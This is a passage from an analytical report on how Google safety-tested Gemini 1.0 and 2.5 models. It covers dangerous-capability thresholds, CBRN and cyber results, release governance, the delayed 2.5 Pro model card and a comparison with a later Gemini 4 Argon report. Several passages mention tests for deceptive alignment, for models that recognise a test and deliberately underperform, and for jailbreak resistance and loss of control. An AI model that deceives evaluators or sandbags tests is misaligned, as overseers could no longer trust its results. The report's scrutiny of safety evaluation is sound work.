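These results did not trigger an alert because Google had set the threshold above human performance. It argued that AI should catch up with people first on short tasks that need little background knowledge. That is reasonable, since real AI research involves longer projects and much more context. But it also means that a model can match experts on the test without triggering an alert, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal, and Google does not publish it. Deep Think's average normalised score of 0.96 was also below the threshold.

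Google had no dedicated test for Machine Learning R&D Uplift 1. It inferred from the RE-Bench results that the models had probably not reached that level, so it answered "likely no" rather than "no."

### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

For Gemini 1.0, experts judged answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They assessed each answer's accuracy and its usefulness to a non-expert. Google tested chemical knowledge with more than 360 closed-ended questions. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

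Google used a similar mix for 2.5 Pro. The model outscored every earlier Gemini on public multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry. Such tests are better for ruling out danger than for proving it, because planning an attack takes this kind of knowledge but also much more.

The more important evidence came from experts who read the model's answers to open-ended questions about different stages of an attack. They found many answers detailed and accurate, and some potentially usable. But the model did not consistently enable a would-be attacker to complete the most difficult steps, so Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Google's own open-ended tests did not cover chemical weapons, which it left to outside testers.

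Those testers reached similar conclusions about a May version of 2.5 Pro. One group had specialists play attackers with limited time and resources, and found the model's instructions on chemistry and biology too general to enable an attack. Another group found its answers on radiological and nuclear subjects accurate but not detailed enough to act on. Neither group tested the final version.

Google decided that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift 1, but it needed more evidence to say whether the model had reached the CCL itself. It released the model with additional safeguards, which were not in place during these capability tests.

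The decision rested mainly on the model's general abilities and on the views of 15 experts, eight from the company and seven from outside. They worked through specific attack scenarios and estimated how much the model would improve an attacker's chances and how much time it would save. They thought it would help substantially more than web search with some stages, but disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed without it. Early results from separate outside testing were more mixed. The model was better at planning and sometimes gave usable technical help, but it also made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

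## How the results reached release decisions and the public

During development, RSC members look at early ethics and safety assessments of a Gemini model's new capabilities and give feedback. Before release, they review the assurance results.

Before the first Gemini launch, the RSC met to learn about the different assurance evaluations so that its members would understand the results they were about to receive, according to Weidinger and colleagues. A violation rate, for example, means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the prompts were. Holding the briefing first was sensible because it let members decide which results would worry them before they knew how the model had done. Whether the council did this is not public.

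For Gemini 2.5, Google also gave the findings to the teams putting the models into products, and those teams used the findings when adding protections such as safety filters. A weak result therefore doesn't have to stop a release. If a model handles hateful images badly, a product team can add a filter that blocks the worst answers. But assurance evaluators test the model without filters, so someone also has to test the finished product to find out whether the filter works.

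Findings from outside testers went through more steps. The groups that tested 2.5 Pro chose their own methods and wrote their own reports, and Google paid them for their time. They then gave Google DeepMind their prompts and the model's answers. Its specialists rated how severe the answers were, noted whether any crossed a CCL, and passed the findings to the developers, the product policy teams and the company's governance bodies.

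### Product reviews for Gemini 1.0

The Google AI Principles team reviewed products built on Gemini 1.0 before launch. The paper *Gemini* describes additional testing of the Gemini Advanced chatbot. A group of 164 Google testers in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries and conversations, and raters gave more than 100,000 safety ratings. Tens of thousands of employees tried the product in the first 14 hours of an internal trial. Outside the company, Google collected feedback from 120 experienced users and prominent commentators, and hired security testers to try to break the chatbot's protections.

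Some of the resulting protections were warnings from Google that users should double-check the chatbot's answers and not rely on them as medical, legal or financial advice. Medical advice was one of the model's weakest areas in the content tests, so the warning addressed a real problem, although Google doesn't say that the test result prompted it. Warnings don't change the model's behaviour, and they depend on people reading them.

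Businesses and developers got Gemini Ultra through Google's cloud services, where the product review had more concrete effects. Google ran additional safety evaluations on the kinds of data businesses use, in several modalities. It also turned safety filters on by default and added safety guidance to the developer documentation.

### What Google changed after the tests

Google's tests of Gemini 1.0 with adversarial images led to a dedicated programme on multimodal safety. Staff had to find images as varied as those users would upload, and they needed better tools for recognising when an image and a question were harmful together. Google saw improvement in Pro and Ultra after this work. It is unclear how much credit the assurance evaluators deserve, whose findings Google doesn't report separately for 1.0.

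The cyber alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro set off a response plan under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google committed to testing its models' cyber capabilities more often and to speeding up its work on protections. There is some evidence that it did test more often. It repeated part of the cyber testing on the May version instead of waiting for the next regular round, and it reported in June that no model had reached the CCL in the additional tests. It gave much less detail about its work on protections, so outsiders can't tell what it built or when.

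### Who decides, and can a bad result stop a launch?

Google describes the RSC's power inconsistently. In the 2.5 report, it writes that the council "informs release decisions", which suggests that someone else makes them. But in the May 2025 model card for 2.5 Pro, it writes that the council reviewed the assurance data and "made release decisions". The 1.0 report is closer to the first description, since Google writes there that assessments and assurance evaluations "inform deployment decisions".

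The difference may only reflect loose drafting. Both descriptions may also be partly right, if the RSC approves the model and product executives decide when and where to launch it. The 1.0 report says Google prepares an internal model card for each "approved version" of a model, so some form of approval exists, but the report doesn't name who has the final say.

It is just as hard to tell whether any test score can block a release. The child safety thresholds are the most likely to, because Google calls them "launch thresholds", so a model presumably has to meet them to launch. But Google doesn't say what happens to a model that falls short, or whether anyone can grant an exception.

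The thresholds for dangerous capabilities have clearer consequences, but a model that reaches one can still be released. Google released two more versions of 2.5 Pro after the March version reached the cyber alert threshold. Reaching an alert threshold triggers a response plan, and the natural response to reaching a CCL is to add protections. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this basic design of identifying dangerous capability levels, testing for them and preparing mitigations in advance.

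In its accounts of safety testing for Gemini 1.0 and 2.5, Google does not report delaying, narrowing or refusing a launch because of an assurance result. The closest case is Deep Think, which it released with additional safeguards after the model reached the alert threshold for CBRN.

The public has no example of the process stopping a release, but this is only weak evidence that the evaluations lack the power to stop one. Google writes technical reports about models it has released, so a model that failed badly enough to be cancelled might never get one. Developers may also fix a problem before the final review, leaving the council nothing to refuse. Still, without an example, the public has to trust that the process can stop a release.

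### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including its safety evaluations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which call for public transparency about testing and an explanation of how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in it.

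On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had completed development and assurance evaluations before the release and that documentation was coming. A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that none had appeared. The spokesperson also had not answered when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

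On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said the card was missing because the release was experimental, meant to collect feedback from limited use before a full launch. Doshi said the card would come with the full launch. But by then, as TIME later pointed out, Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. A release on that scale does not seem limited in any way that matters for safety.

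The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long according to Fortune and eight according to TIME, with only a brief section on safety. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests, according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He also raised the possibility that Google had the results but now withheld them until a model's full release. Google said that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

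Bankston's suspicion conflicts with Google's statement about the assurance evaluations, but it could still be right about the tests for dangerous capabilities. The spokesperson didn't mention those separately, and by 2025 Google was listing them apart from baseline assurance. In the May card, Google writes that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. That would be a reason to release 2.5 Pro before the model's own results were complete, but it doesn't prove that Google did so.

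Relying on the older model's results would have been consistent with the alert system. The prediction that 2.5 Pro would not reach a CCL was correct, but the model did pass the cyber alert threshold, so the safety margin had shrunk. Google also became more cautious about the reasoning behind such predictions. It wrote in the May card that if a model stays below an alert threshold, "we can assume" its successors won't reach the CCL before the next regular tests. In the June report, it described their reaching the CCL by then as only "unlikely".

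On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the short card with a 17-page version that included detailed results for dangerous capabilities. The technical report followed in June, with findings from outside testers. Google had said it would publish a full report once per model family. Bankston worried that Google might then release specialised versions, such as one tuned for cybersecurity, without their own safety results, even though extra training can change how a model behaves. Google's separate cards for models such as Deep Think partly address this concern.

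### The lawmakers' letter and the UK institute

On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter to Google DeepMind signed by 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. They called the delay a breach of trust and rejected the argument that an "experimental" label excused it. As Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they asked the company to:

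- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a set timetable;
- name the government agencies and other outside testers involved in each release, and say when they did their testing.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". It also told TIME that the institute had received 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March, but didn't say exactly when. The other testers it named were Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

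So the institute couldn't have influenced the March release, though it may have tested the model before the full launch in June. Whether Google kept its word on testing depends partly on whether the March release or the June launch counts as deployment. The letter, as published by PauseAI (2025), quotes a commitment to test models "before deploying" them, with independent evaluators taking part "as appropriate". In Google's view, the March version was a trial and deployment came later. The lawmakers' definition suits the purpose of the promise better, because a dangerous model can do harm as soon as people can use it. Even under that definition, "as appropriate" leaves Google some room to release a model without outside testing.

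Google's position is weaker on disclosure. It promised to explain how governments are involved, "if at all", which commits it to answering even if they are not involved. Reporters asked in April and did not get a clear reply until August.

PauseAI also said in its background notes to the letter that none of Google's later reports stated whether governments had taken part, which is a slight overstatement. In the June report, Google says that it brings in outside groups, including "a government body", to test models with new capabilities or much better performance. But this describes its general process, and Google doesn't name the body there or say when it tested 2.5 Pro.

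### Which versions were tested?

Google updated Gemini 2.5 Pro twice between March and June and didn't repeat every test each time. It identifies versions by date, so 03-25 is the March version.

| Version | Baseline assurance | Dangerous-capability tests | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03-25, experimental | Low violation rates across modalities | All four risk areas, including deceptive alignment | No results reported for this version |
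| 05-06, preview | Child safety only | Some cyber tests | Several weeks of testing by outside groups |
| June, full release | Results for "2.5 Pro", with no version given | Newer cyber results; deceptive alignment results still from 03-25 | Not tested by the outside groups |

Retesting everything after every small update would be slow, and many updates probably make little difference to safety. Google relied on the March results unless it had a reason to look again, and the cyber alert was such a reason for the May version.

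On Google's own benchmarks, however, the May version was better than the March version at generating code but worse at competition mathematics. The June report gives a higher score on the hard key skills challenges than either earlier version got, though chance or a different number of attempts could explain some of the increase. If the final version was more capable, the outside testers' findings on cyberattacks would slightly understate what it could do.

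The deceptive alignment results have a similar weakness. The March version did poorly enough on those tests that a small update probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, but Google reports no later run to confirm this.

The June report is also unclear about the last version Google tested. Google says in the summary that the results cover versions up to 06-05, but in the text it says they cover versions up to 06-17. The discrepancy wouldn't matter if both labels refer to the same model, but Google doesn't explain it.

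Flash had no outside testing by the time of the report. Google reserves its external programme for the most capable models with the largest gains, and had used it only for 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. That is a reasonable use of a small number of experts if the main worry is new dangerous capabilities. It makes less sense for content policies and bias, where a smaller model can behave worse than a larger one and may reach more people because it is cheaper to run.

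### Comparison with Gemini 4 Argon

Google has since devoted much more space to severe risks. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to more than 90 pages, compared with 17 for the expanded card on 2.5 Pro. Its chapters on frontier safety are arranged by type of risk, with separate sections on outside testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation was not among the CCLs that Google used for 2.5.

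Google also examines whether the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform. A model that did so would look safer than it is, so this matters for every result based on a low score. Other sections cover how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules) and whether people could lose control of the model.

Google has also changed how it assesses whether its models speed up AI research. For 2.5 Pro, it inferred from a single benchmark that the model probably couldn't speed up AI progress substantially. For Argon, it made a broader assessment and found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work.
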